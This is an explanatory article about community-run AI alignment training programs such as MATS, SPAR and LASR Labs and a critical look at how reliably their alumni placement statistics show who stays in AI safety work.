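# Community-run alignment training programs and where their alumni go

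## What are these training programs, and who runs them?

Community-run alignment training programs are courses, bootcamps and research fellowships that prepare people for work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Small nonprofits run most of them, mostly in Berkeley and London, and participants usually spend between a week and six months in one. They award no degrees. The best known, a research fellowship called MATS, began in late 2021, and 631 people had taken part in it by September 2026.

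AI safety is work meant to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. Its technical core is alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. People disagree about what else the field includes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the simplest definition, any research that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI, fits poorly with how people in the field think and talk. History partly explains the mismatch. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), AI safety took shape around alignment in the mid-2010s and grew out of Nick Bostrom's and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on artificial general intelligence as an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future.

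The AI safety community is the network of nonprofits, funders, forums, shared offices and researchers that grew largely out of effective altruism (a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good) and LessWrong (a web forum devoted to clear reasoning and, from early on, to AI risk). Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how the community's ideas spread and identified four channels, which are career advice and web forums, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) uses the same study to describe close-knit networks that rely heavily on trust and reputation, which creates some risk of groupthink. A program is community-run if an organization in this network runs it, rather than a university, a government or an AI company.

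### Why the field trains its own people

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, estimates in its guide *AI safety fieldbuilding* that the number of people working full time on reducing risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025. Fieldbuilding is the community's word for recruiting, training and connecting people so that a research field grows. In 2017 a newcomer had almost nobody to learn from. The few academic groups, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, could take only a handful of people.

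AI Safety Camp was the first of the current programs. In its February 2018 proposal, *AI Safety Research Camp*, the organizers complained that too few experts had time to train anyone, so they described an "on-ramp" that would use little of that time. They also thought it would be a quick way for people to find out whether research suited them, without spending years on a master's or a PhD, though they did not see it as a full replacement for either.

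Linda Linsefors, a physicist who wanted people to work with, had the idea for AI Safety Camp around the time of an effective altruism conference in London in November 2017. Five months later, 20 participants spent ten days on Gran Canaria in five research teams, with no teachers. It cost €11,572, or €579 per participant, according to the camp's own accounts. The organizers said the camp was for people "already on board with the general ideas" and that they were not trying to win over researchers from neighboring fields. The camp has since reached its eleventh edition, and its organizers describe it on the funding site Manifund as part incubator and part talent funnel.

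MATS started even smaller, with a single mentor, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. SERI, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, announced it in December 2021 as a trial of a program for "ML Alignment Theory Scholars". The organizers asked the discussion leaders of an online course, AGI Safety Fundamentals, to name promising participants. They interviewed these participants and paid them for six weeks, at ten hours a week, to each explain and extend an existing piece of alignment research, usually a post from the Alignment Forum. Hubinger then chose who would go on to two months of original work. About five people did that first round of research, according to Ryan Kidd, who was one of them and now co-directs MATS, in an early 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. The two founders, Victor Warlop and Oliver Zhang,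 left, and Kidd and Christian Smith took over. A couple of years later, Kidd and Smith made MATS an independent charity.

SERI's long-term goal was a "self-sustaining community of alignment theorist mentees and mentors". The funder Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in 2025, described one purpose of the second cohort as connecting scholars with the Berkeley alignment research community. So alumni who stay in the community and come back to teach in it are doing what the founders hoped. This may also have a drawback for the field. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building an intellectual world of their own, researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's problems but perhaps also lost some of its strengths.

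MATS has grown quickly. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues reported that its fifth cohort, in the winter of 2023–24, had 63 scholars and 20 mentors. Kidd counted 446 past fellows at the start of 2026, and by August the total was 631. MATS moved from two cohorts a year to three in 2026, and its first autumn cohort ran for 10 weeks, from September 28 to December 4. The winter cohort that starts in January 2027 lasts 12 weeks.

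MATS's name has changed along with its program. "ML Alignment Theory Scholars" became "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars", which MATS still used on one page of its site in May 2026. In its *Frequently asked questions*, the initials now stand for "Machine Alignment Transparency and Security". Theory is now one of seven tracks, alongside empirical research, strategy and forecasting, policy and governance, systems security, biosecurity, and founding new organizations.

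### The ladder of programs

Few people come to MATS with no preparation. In *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* (April 2026), Kairos and Constellation, two nonprofits that run their own programs, describe a researcher's usual path as an introductory course at BlueDot Impact, followed by the ARENA bootcamp, the part-time SPAR fellowship, MATS, and then a junior research job.

BlueDot Impact grew out of the same online course that supplied the first MATS participants. According to 80,000 Hours, it has a staff of seven and has reached more than 7,000 people. Bootcamps come next, and the well-known ones are ARENA and ML4Good. They teach practical machine learning, the programming and model training that most alignment research now requires. EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety*, an index of posts on the subject, lists a call for ARENA's seventh round and another for ML4Good's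 summer 2026 bootcamps.

A mentored research fellowship here means a paid, fixed-term program, usually two to six months long, in which participants work on a research or policy project instead of taking lessons. Their mentor already does such work for a living. Besides MATS, these programs include LASR Labs and Pivotal in London, ERA in Cambridge, and PIBBSS, which looks for people trained in other sciences. SPAR belongs with them, although its participants work part time and remotely. It began at UC Berkeley in 2023 and moved to Kairos the following year. Kairos (2026) calls SPAR the largest research training program in the field and expected to admit well over 500 people in the autumn round from 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 applications six months earlier. The interviewer on the Cognitive Revolution called MATS the largest. Both descriptions are defensible, since SPAR takes far more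 people at a time, while MATS fellows work full time and receive housing and an office.

Other programs focus on policy. Fellows in GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* spend three months in London on an AI governance research project of their choice. The Horizon fellowship in the United States and the Talos fellowship in the European Union have the more practical aim of getting people into policy jobs. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) counts roughly 15 to 20 governance and policy fellowships within the community and gives a guess that they train some hundreds of people a year.

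The newest programs serve people at later stages of training or those going into work other than research. Constellation, which hosts many of the field's researchers at its Berkeley center, runs the Astra Fellowship for emerging researchers and, with Kairos, a three-month residency for prospective managers of projects and organizations. In August 2026 MATS announced a Residency that supports researchers for 6 to 24 months, so people can stay in community programs much longer than the word "training" suggests.

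### How a MATS cohort works

Applications for the winter 2027 MATS cohort opened on August 18, 2026 and closed on September 6. Applicants first submit their background, some written answers and the names of two referees, and take a 20-minute reasoning test. They choose one or more tracks. Those on the empirical track who pass the first stage take one or two standard assessments of research judgment and technical skill before picking streams. The coding assessment takes three to five hours. Applicants on the other tracks go straight to picking streams. A stream is a research agenda with one or more mentors, and MATS compares applying to one with approaching a PhD supervisor.

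From then on, the mentors do most of the choosing. They read the applications to their own streams, often interview applicants or set them a task, and rank those they want to work with. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Google DeepMind, has asked applicants to spend ten hours researching a question of their own. According to MATS, applicants rank the streams too, and a matching procedure combines the two sets of rankings so that each successful applicant gets a single offer. Kidd put the acceptance rate for a recent cohort at 4 or 5 percent of everyone who filled in the first form, and about 7 percent of those who then applied to particular mentors. The median fellow is 27. About a fifth don't have a bachelor's degree yet, and about 15 percent have a PhD.

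Fellows spend 40 hours a week on research in Berkeley or London. They meet their mentor for at least an hour a week and exchange messages in between. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, a MATS staff member who keeps the project moving, helps when it gets stuck, and assists with grant applications. Fellows submit a research plan around the middle of the program and present their results at a symposium at the end. They are grant recipients, not employees. MATS pays each fellow a stipend of $19,200 for the 12 weeks, or $1,600 a week, and covers travel, housing and weekday meals. It also offers a computing budget of $24,000, and in its August announcement it allowed technical projects up to $16,000 a month.

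Fellows do not receive a qualification, and MATS advises people who mainly want an academic credential or a line on a résumé to reconsider. Kidd said employers value a paper with the fellow's name on it, a reference from a senior researcher, and proof that the fellow passed a hard selection process. The mentors for winter 2027 include staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, and nonprofits such as Redwood Research, so the reference may well come from someone at an organization where the fellow later applies.

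Fellows with a strong project and their mentor's backing can apply to stay for 6 or 12 months after the initial 12 weeks, with a stipend of $7,680 a month. MATS approves about 80 percent of these applications, and Kidd said that around three quarters of all fellows continue this way. Fellows who take the longer extension are still on a MATS stipend well over a year after arriving, so anyone counting alumni in jobs has to decide how to classify them.

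### The scale of training in 2026

The nonprofits Kairos and Constellation estimate that research fellowships will train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, compared with about 300 in fellowships for other work, such as journalism, policy, communications and founding organizations. 80,000 Hours rounds the research figure to about 2,000.

The estimate is a projection based on public and private information and an extrapolation from actual numbers up to late 2024. It covers 20 very different programs, from MATS to the volunteer-based AI Safety Camp. One of them is Anthropic's own fellowship, so the total is not limited to community-run programs. The method probably adds up places, in which case it counts someone who does SPAR in the spring and MATS in the autumn twice.

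Even a much lower number would be large for a field of this size. Kairos and Constellation say a few thousand researchers work in AI safety, while 80,000 Hours gives a figure of over a thousand people in 2025. Kidd, citing an analysis by Stephen McAleese, put the field's growth at about 25 percent a year. For a field of one to three thousand people, that would mean roughly 250 to 750 more each year. Some fellows are students who will return to finish a degree, and growth may have sped up since. Still, on these figures the programs produce more people than there are new jobs in the field, and many of them must go into another fellowship, live on a grant, or find work elsewhere.

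### Where alumni can go

The proposal for the 2018 camp already had a list of likely destinations: internships at DeepMind or at one of the university institutes, posts at safety organizations, research grants, and independent work. Government was not on it. Today there are four broad possibilities:

- **Frontier AI companies**, which build the most capable models. MATS lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among its alumni's employers.
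- **Universities**, for a doctorate or a research post, for example at Berkeley, New York University or the Mila institute in Montreal.
- **Government**, including bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models.
- **The community's own organizations**: research nonprofits such as Redwood Research, METR and Apollo Research, funders, the training programs themselves, and independent research on a grant.

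MATS's headline figure, that 75 percent of its pre-2026 alumni work in "AI alignment, transparency, and security", cuts across all four.

Some people's careers also span several of these organizations. Johannes Treutlein was a MATS fellow under Hubinger in the summer of 2022, began a PhD at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and since 2024 has worked on alignment at Anthropic, where Hubinger now works too. Nina Panickssery went from MATS to Anthropic and has since mentored fellows at both SPAR and MATS. Joseph Bloom, another alumnus, leads a team at the UK AI Security Institute. MATS chose these people for its home page, so they are weak evidence about the average fellow, but their careers show how hard it is to tell when someone has left a program.

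Safety teams inside companies are the hardest to classify as part of the community or outside it. Someone like Panickssery has a corporate employer and still trains the community's newcomers. A summary of Shazeda Ahmed's research at Princeton CITP, the university's center for technology policy, describes the community's members as dispersed through the tech industry, academia and policy organizations. On that view, someone can take a job at Anthropic or in Whitehall and still belong to the community. There is also a good case for treating company teams as separate. A frontier company has customers and investors to satisfy, most of its staff never took part in a community program, and it can put a safety method into a product that millions of people use, which a nonprofit in Berkeley cannot.

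Whether alumni stay within a closed circle depends largely on whether the safety teams at frontier companies count as part of the community. In a hypothetical group of 100 alumni, 30 work at frontier companies, 10 at universities, 10 in government and 50 at the community's own organizations. Half of them have left the community if the companies count as outside it, but only a fifth have if all 30 company employees work on safety teams and those teams count as inside.

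## Where do MATS alumni work, and how solid are the numbers?

Most people who finish MATS keep working in AI safety, at least for the first few years. MATS puts the share at 75 or 80 percent, depending on which alumni it counts. Both numbers have flaws, but the true share is probably still a majority. It is harder to tell what kind of safety work alumni do and how many have a salary rather than a grant.

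MATS itself gathered the four main sets of figures. It published the two from 2024 in detailed write-ups that describe many of the figures' weaknesses. Each of the later two is a single line in material meant to attract applicants.

| Date | Alumni covered | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | Those who finished before 2026, about 446 | None given | 75% work in alignment, transparency and security |
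| Autumn 2025 | Those who finished before 2025, about 300 | None given | 80% work in AI safety or security |
| December 2024 | 36 fellows from the spring 2024 extension; 18 replied | Survey and interviews | 61% full time on safety, 22% partly; 17% had no job |
| Early to mid-2024 | About 157 people from the first four programs; 72 replied | Survey | 49% employed in alignment or control, 29% independent |

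### Seventy-five percent and eighty percent

The 75 percent comes from the program's home page, MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, as it stood in September 2026. The page gives no date, method or number of people for the count. MATS applies the figure to those who finished before 2026, but the home page uses only the word "alumni", a few lines below the total of 631 participants. The figure would mean about 335 people if it covers the 446 whom Kidd counted at the start of 2026, or 473 if it covers all 631, and that larger group would have to include many fellows who had barely finished the program.

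In its autumn 2025 call for applications, MATS wrote that 80 percent of the alumni who finished before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. An April 2024 conference abstract, kept on the Longterm Wiki, reports 213 scholars in the first five programs. The summer 2024 program had 90 more, according to Ryan Kidd's LessWrong comments, collected in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*. That makes about 300 alumni, or slightly fewer because some took part twice, so 80 percent is about 240 people.

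MATS repeated the figure in its call for the summer 2026 program, which said that "about 80% of alumni" worked in the field. The call omitted the limit to pre-2025 alumni and gave a total of 446 fellows, so a reader who multiplied the two would get 357 people instead of 240. By May 2026 MATS had restored the limit, but the total beside it had grown to 527. So the 80 percent that applicants saw in the spring of 2026 was most likely the count from the autumn before, and it left out everyone who had finished in the previous sixteen months.

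The drop from 80 to 75 percent could have happened without anyone leaving the field. Suppose all 300 older alumni stayed where they were, with 240 of them in safety work. Adding everyone who finished in 2025 brings the group to 446. If 75 percent of that group works in safety, that is about 335 people, including about 95 of the 146 newcomers, or 65 percent. A lower share is to be expected among recent alumni, since some have gone back to finish a degree and others are still looking for a job. More of the older alumni may even have entered the field than left it during the year, while the newest cohorts lowered the average. To show a real fall, MATS would have to follow the same people over time or count each cohort the same length of time after it finished.

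MATS also changed its label for the work it counts, from "AI safety/security" in 2025 to alignment, transparency and security in 2026. The two labels may mean the same thing, with the newer one chosen to match what the initials now stand for, but some jobs fit more easily under the old one. Kay Kozaronek, one of the alumni on the home page, works on AI Safety Connect, an organization that brings diplomats together with people from AI safety. Almost anyone would call that AI safety work, though it is neither alignment research nor security.

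The autumn 2025 notice also gives a count that may be more useful than the 80 percent, because an employer is easier to check than whether someone works on safety. MATS wrote that the alumni in safety work included more than 200 at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, the think tank RAND, Redwood Research, METR, Apollo Research "and more". Two hundred out of 300 is two thirds. If MATS took the 200 from all 450 people who had participated by then, which the wording makes less likely, the share would still be 44 percent. "And more" could cover almost any employer, and Google DeepMind and RAND both have many staff who work on other subjects. Even so, the count makes a very low true share hard to believe.

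That sentence doesn't show how the 200 divide between companies, nonprofits and government. On its home page, MATS lists 24 employers that have hired alumni, from Anthropic to Coefficient Giving, and four university groups that alumni have joined. The list doesn't show how many alumni went to each, and it still counts people who have since left.

### The survey of the first four programs

The fullest and oldest account of what alumni do comes from a survey MATS conducted in early to mid-2024. It covered people from the first four programs, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023, and 72 of them (46 percent) responded. Of these, 49 percent (35 people) were "working/interning on AI alignment/control", where control means methods for keeping an AI system from doing serious damage even if it is misaligned. Another 29 percent (21 people) were doing alignment research independently.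 One person reported capabilities work, which MATS had first put at 7 percent of respondents and then corrected. About 15 people, a fifth of the respondents, were doing something else.

A bachelor's was the highest degree for 40 percent of the group, a master's for another 40 percent, and a doctorate for 20 percent. Since MATS, 54 percent had passed the first round of interviews for a job, and of those who gave details, 64 percent had accepted an offer. If everyone who passed a first round gave details, about 25 people accepted offers, ten fewer than said they were working or interning in the field. The difference could be people who were in doctoral programs, had founded their own companies or already held their jobs.

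The survey categories don't separate the sectors. When a reader asked whether "alignment/control" included safety roles at the big AI companies, MATS replied that alumni on those companies' safety teams had generally chosen it. So the 49 percent combines people at Anthropic with people at nonprofits. It may also include some students. Among the descriptions MATS chose as representative, one person was in the first year of graduate school at Oxford and continuing research begun at MATS, another was working on the theory of agents at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and a third was co-founding a for-profit safety company.

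### The alumni who did not reply

More than half of the people from those four programs did not answer, so the survey has no information on what they were doing. But one can calculate the most their answers could have changed the result.

If 72 people are 46 percent of the group, the whole group had about 157 members. (As a check, the 213 people from the first five programs, minus the 63 in the fifth, would be 150, which is close.) Of the 72 who answered, 56 were in the field, either employed or independent. That leaves 85 people about whom nothing is certain. At one extreme, none of the 85 was in the field, and at the other extreme, all of them were:

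- lowest possible share: 56 ÷ 157 = 36 percent
- highest possible share: (56 + 85) ÷ 157 = 90 percent

The 78 percent that MATS reported necessarily lies inside this range. The range is wide because it allows for any outcome among the non-respondents, and neither end is believable. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to be in the field, the true share would be 57 percent.

Of the 157 early alumni, 56 reported in the survey that they were working in the field. A majority is 79, so most of the early alumni were still in the field in 2024 if at least 23 of the 85 non-respondents (27 percent) were. For most to have left, nearly three quarters of the non-respondents would have to have left, compared with about a fifth of the respondents. That is possible, but it would require an unusually strong link between leaving the field and ignoring the survey.

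The same calculation gives a weaker result for paid work. Only 35 respondents were working or interning, so the share among all 157 alumni could be anywhere from 22 to 76 percent. For a majority to have had such a position, 44 of the 85 non-respondents (52 percent) would have needed one, a higher rate than among respondents. The survey is decent evidence that most early alumni stayed in AI safety in some way, but it doesn't support the idea that most had found a job in the field.

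Whether the missing alumni would raise or lower the result is a matter of judgment. People who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it. One small hint of this is that two of the three alumni who eventually reported capabilities work first answered in September 2024, too late for the main results. Survey researchers sometimes treat late respondents as a rough stand-in for people who never reply. But unhappy alumni did answer, including one who wrote that the experience had been "slightly negative" overall and had left them feeling out of place in the AI safety community. Busy people also skip surveys, including those with demanding jobs at safety organizations. All of this is consistent with a true share of 60 or 70 percent.

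### Looking people up instead of asking them

In the discussion under the survey, a reader asked what share of alumni had gone to the big AI companies in any role. Kidd replied that the survey data were incomplete but that the information was usually public. Kidd added that MATS was researching where each person had ended up and would share the results separately. The 80 percent that MATS quoted a year later may well come from that work, but the notice does not explain the method.

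Looking people up avoids much of the non-response problem, since someone who ignores a survey may still have a public profile that lists an employer. But profiles go out of date, as do the biographies on the MATS home page. That page lists Robert Krzyzanowski under Poseidon Research, but his biography there says he is an independent researcher. It lists Jay Bailey under Arcadia Impact, but his biography describes a former employee of the UK AI Security Institute who is "now looking to contribute to technical AI safety". In both cases the heading and the text probably date from different times. If a program's showcase of a dozen or so people has two such cases, a count of several hundred profiles will have quite a few.

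Job titles can also make it hard to tell what alumni work on. Dan Valentine is a Member of Technical Staff at Anthropic, a title that could cover work on safety or on making the models more powerful. His biography says he works mainly on safety and alignment, but many profiles give only a title. Some alumni have no public profile, and those between jobs have the least to list on one.

Survey respondents also decide for themselves whether their work is alignment research. In a count from profiles, the person deciding may never have spoken to them, and if MATS does the counting, that person works for an organization that benefits from a high number. This is no reason to suspect MATS of cheating, since it published the awkward results of its own extension report. But borderline cases will tend to be counted as alignment research, and there are many of them because the field is young and loosely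 defined.

### Five months after an extension

The extension report covers a smaller and more select group. MATS accepted 36 of the 50 fellows who applied for the extension that ran from April to July 2024. They needed their mentor's backing and outside funding, generally from Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker within effective altruism. About five months after the extension ended, MATS asked them what they were doing, and half replied.

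Each of the 18 respondents accounts for 5.6 percentage points. Six were doing independent research, four were in PhD programs, one worked at a technical safety organization, one was building skills in industry outside AI safety, and three had not found a job. The other three probably include the co-founder of a new organization, Decode Research, and someone who had taken a technical job outside safety at a frontier company, since MATS mentions both separately.

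The report isn't entirely consistent. In its summary, MATS puts 6 percent of respondents (one person) at technical safety organizations, but further down it puts about 17 percent (three people) at "established orgs". Both figures can be right if some of the established organizations do other things besides safety, but quoting only one is misleading. Here too, half of the group didn't respond, so among all 36 fellows the share without a job could have been anywhere from 8 to 58 percent, and the share working full time on safety from 31 to 81 percent. MATS warns that the sample is small and that those who replied may not be typical, though it adds that the results matched what its staff had heard informally from alumni.

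Near the end of the extension, 16 fellows told MATS their plans. Nearly all ranked a job at an existing safety organization first (about 43 percent) or second (about 56 percent). Where MATS could match plans to results, it found one fellow who had clearly succeeded in getting such a job. It found no clear successes among those who had planned to join a frontier company, though several had tried. Academia was easier to get into, and two fellows who had most wanted to do a PhD were doing one. Most of the 16 had also worried about their technical readiness, and some cited the three to five years of engineering experience that top companies ask for.

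MATS called the unemployment a partial failure of its own process for helping people leave. It counted any paid position as employment, including a place in another program, so the three unemployed people had no paid position of any kind. MATS attributed this partly to there being fewer safety positions than researchers who want them, and partly to fellows not having a good backup plan. It proposed regular career coaching and earlier checks for fellows who might have trouble finding work.

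These results look worse than the 80 percent, even though all 36 fellows belong to the group it covers. The two can be reconciled because the extension fellows were only about an eighth of that group, and by autumn 2025 they'd had most of another year to find work. Much also depends on how strictly one defines safety work. In December 2024, 11 of the 18 respondents were working on it full time, which is the report's 61 percent. Including the four others who were doing some safety-related work raises the share to 83 percent.

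### What counts as safety work

Those four people change the extension result by 22 points. In the 2024 survey, including independent researchers raises the result by 29 points, from 49 to 78 percent. MATS has a principled reason for including them. In a retrospective on its winter 2023–24 program, MATS described its purpose as helping people work at existing organizations, found new ones, or pursue independent research. By that standard, a fellow who wins a six-month grant to continue a MATS project is as much a success as one who is hired by Google DeepMind.

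Some alumni do independent research by choice, and others do it while they wait for something else. One respondent to the 2024 survey had about ten project ideas and planned to start with the quick ones. MATS reported that several of the extension fellows, by contrast, were continuing with independent research while they looked for a permanent position. The grants are short. Kidd has written that fellows ideally shouldn't feel pushed into highly competitive grant applications so early in their research careers, and would like some of them to have a year or two of funding without "6-month grant timelines looming over them". One alumnus told MATS that after years of applying for safety jobs, living on short-term grants had become too stressful. Another called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome".

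When MATS asked in its 2024 survey what help would be valuable, 39 percent of respondents (about 28 people) wanted job recommendations. Only 16 respondents were outside the field, so at least 12 people whom MATS counted as working on alignment would still have liked help finding a job.

Academic work is also hard to classify, because a yes-or-no count can't reflect partial involvement. One of the 2024 respondents was a postdoctoral researcher on "non-alignment topics" who thought about alignment in their spare time. Another was back at Imperial College, trying to turn an idea from MATS into a PhD project. Most people would leave out the postdoc and count the doctoral student, but a doctorate takes years and its topic can change.

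An unsigned analysis of a later MATS survey shows how misleading unclear categories can be. The survey, from the third quarter of 2025, drew 123 responses, roughly 27 percent of everyone who had taken part in MATS by then, and the analyst used 106 of them. Depending on the cohort, 50 to 100 percent of respondents are listed at a "frontier lab" and 83 to 100 percent at an "AI safety org". The two figures add up to well over 100 percent in every cohort, so many respondents must be counted in both categories.

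The problem is clearest in the most recent cohort, 18 fellows from the extension that followed the summer 2025 program. The analysis counts all 18 as working at a frontier lab and 17 of them as also working at a safety organization. But in the third quarter of 2025 these fellows were finishing the main program or just starting the extension, with MATS paying for their research, so they almost certainly weren't all employees of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Perhaps some of them gave their mentor's employer, or perhaps the analyst filled in the categories that way. The written conclusions also put the share at safety organizations at "50–80%+", while the results show 83 percent or more. The analyst warns that the survey attracted engaged and successful alumni, and suggests reading it as an upper bound on the program's effects. The placement figures can't be used even that way, because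 it is unclear what they measure.

### When people are counted

The time since the program varies widely between datasets. The extension fellows had finished about five months earlier, the people in the 2024 survey between half a year and more than two years earlier, and the alumni behind the 80 percent between one year and three and a half years earlier. A count taken soon after the program includes people who are still looking for work, while a later count includes people who found a safety job and then left it. A single percentage for everyone combines the two, so it can stay at 80 even if alumni find jobs sooner and more of them later leave.

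Extensions make early counts especially hard to interpret. In the autumn of 2025, 75 of the 98 people in the latest program were going on to a six-month extension, according to MATS. If being on an extension counts as working in AI safety, 77 percent of that cohort was in the field before anyone had found a job. Otherwise, the share would start near zero and rise over the following year. MATS doesn't say in its notices which rule it follows. Counting only people who finished before 2025 avoided most of this problem, because their extensions were over by the autumn. The 75 percent figure includes people who finished as late as the end of 2025, and since extensions can now last a year, some may still have been on MATS funding when MATS counted them.

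A count at one date also misses changes within a career. Thomas Larsen took part in MATS in the summer of 2022 and again the following winter, continued the work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and then left to found an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy. Larsen is now a researcher at the AI Futures Project and a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund. Larsen would have counted as in the field at every stage, so the percentage would not have reflected the moves from technical research to lobbying for legislation and then to forecasting.

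The job market has since changed. Kidd told the podcast host Haimes that in the summer of 2022, when money for AI safety projects was plentiful, everyone came to the San Francisco Bay Area and "very few people got jobs". Kidd thought this was about two years too soon. The 2024 survey and both later percentages average that summer's alumni together with people who finished when Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute were hiring. An applicant in 2026 faces a market with more employers but far more fellows competing for places, so the first cohorts' record is a poor guide to that person's chances.

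## Do other technical programs show the same pattern?

Other full-time fellowships report results much like those of MATS. LASR Labs and Constellation's Astra Fellowship report that 80 to 90 percent of their alumni are in AI safety, and an outside analysis of nine fellowships also found about 80 percent. Bootcamps and part-time programs mostly have far lower figures. These programs take people at an earlier stage, and one of them, ARENA, counts its alumni on the program's last day, so the lower figures don't mean that alumni give up on the field.

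### An outside count of nine fellowships

The widest evidence comes from Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of 647 people from nine fellowships. Clay picked programs that seemed "late-stage", meaning that participants could go straight into a job afterward. MATS, ERA, Pivotal, PIBBSS and Apart Labs train technical researchers, and some also train governance researchers. GovAI, Talos and IAPS (the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank) prepare people for governance and policy work, and Tarbell trains journalists who cover AI.

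Clay worked from LinkedIn, so the dataset includes only people who mention the fellowship on their profile, some of whom were still taking part in it. Clay used AI tools to extract the data, then judged by eye whether each person worked in AI safety. When a reader asked how Clay had defined that, Clay replied that there was no formal definition and that the work had been quick.

By this method, about 80 percent, or some 520 people, were working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. Clay calls the results directional. Two readers were surprised the share was so high. Clay pointed out that MATS had found a very similar share among its own alumni, but agreed it would be surprising if all nine programs kept people in the field as well as MATS does.

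The match with MATS is weaker evidence than it looks, because 218 of the 647 profiles come from MATS and so the two percentages partly describe the same people. Both percentages also depend on informal judgments about what counts as safety work.

The bigger problem is that alumni who left AI safety after a fellowship have little reason to list it on LinkedIn. Clay estimates that the profiles cover at most half of all alumni, which fits the programs' own totals. The dataset has 67 people from Pivotal, which had 129 alumni by April 2026, and 84 from ERA, which has had more than 200 fellows. If the profiles cover exactly half, the share of all alumni who stayed could be anywhere from 40 to 90 percent. It would be 60 percent if the missing alumni were half as likely to have stayed as those in the dataset. So a majority probably stayed, as at MATS, but the 80 percent figure is more likely too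 high than too low.

Alumni of GovAI, Talos, IAPS and Tarbell may have raised the nonprofit share. They make up about a third of the people in the dataset, and many employers in governance research are think tanks. Clay doesn't break down sectors by program, so alumni of the technical programs could be divided quite differently between nonprofits and companies.

### People who do a second fellowship

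Clay's figures on repeat fellowships are more reliable because they don't depend on judging what counts as safety work. Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5 percent) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before, and 72 (11.1 percent) did one afterwards. These groups total 152, so about 13 people did fellowships both before and after, making at least three each.

Clay found the 11.1 percent surprisingly high, since none of the nine programs is meant to be much more senior than the rest, and wrote that it "doesn't feel enormously efficient". A commenter disagreed, arguing that if a fellowship is a mix of mentorship and money to live on during a career change, some people will need three months of it and others six. Both could be right, because a second fellowship may be what one person needs but it also takes a place that a newcomer could have had. Pivotal, for example, accepts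 only about 3 percent of applicants.

The programs differ a good deal. Only 15 of the 218 MATS alumni (6.9 percent) did another fellowship afterwards, while 33 had done one before. The pattern was reversed at ERA, where 17 of 84 alumni (20.2 percent) did another fellowship afterwards and 8 had done one before. Both rates were high at Talos, where 19.4 percent of the 62 alumni did another fellowship afterwards and 17.7 percent had done one before, though only about 3 did both. Clay concludes that ERA may be more of a feeder program than its reputation suggests, and that people seldom need another fellowship after one as prestigious as MATS.

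The gap between MATS and ERA is too large to be due to chance, but prestige may not fully explain it. Most MATS fellows stay on for an extension, which would normally appear on LinkedIn as part of one long fellowship, whereas an ERA fellow who spends the same period at GovAI has two. If extensions counted as second fellowships, MATS would have the highest rate of all. Current participants also lower the rates because they haven't had time to go on to anything else.

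Clay also counted how many people had gone directly between each pair of programs, in either direction. These are the strongest links:

| Programs | People who moved between them |
|---|---|
| MATS and SPAR | 13 |
| GovAI and ERA | 13 |
| MATS and AI Safety Camp | 9 |
| GovAI and IAPS | 9 |
| MATS and ARENA | 7 |
| GovAI and Talos | 7 |
| MATS and ERA | 6 |
| Apart and SPAR | 5 |
| GovAI and Pivotal | 4 |
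| MATS and Talos | 4 |

The links form two clusters, a technical one around MATS and a governance one around GovAI. ERA and Talos connect to both, but the direct link between MATS and GovAI is too weak to appear in the list. Clay was surprised that the governance links were as strong as the technical ones, given how much smaller the governance programs are. The counts are rough. GovAI's four links add up to 33, but only 24 GovAI alumni had done another fellowship, so either some people are counted in several links or the two counts follow different rules.

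Kairos and Constellation describe a usual path from an introductory course through ARENA and SPAR to MATS. By Clay's count, only 15.1 percent of MATS alumni had done any earlier fellowship, and Clay infers that most fellows come from outside this sequence. The true share who had done one is probably higher because, as Clay notes, people are much less likely to list the less competitive programs on LinkedIn, and those are the early steps of the path. Even so, many people seem to enter MATS without completing every earlier step.

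### What the programs themselves publish

The highest figure comes from LASR Labs, a 13-week program in London in which teams of three or four people write a research paper under a supervisor. Its call for the winter 2027 round claims that 90 percent of alumni from earlier cohorts "have gone on to work in AI safety/security", but doesn't give a number of people, a date or a method. The wording could include people who have since left such jobs. LASR Labs may also count the alumni who are doing AI safety research in PhD programs.

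Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, the call for a program that began in September 2026, uses stricter wording, stating that over 80 percent of Astra's first cohort are "now working full-time in AI safety roles". The employers it names include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Redwood Research, METR and two government institutes. When applications opened in April, bruce (2026) wrote in *Astra Fellowship* that 80 percent of the first cohort had "landed" such roles. The same figure can be right for both getting a job and still having it only if almost nobody has left since. Neither notice gives the size of the cohort.

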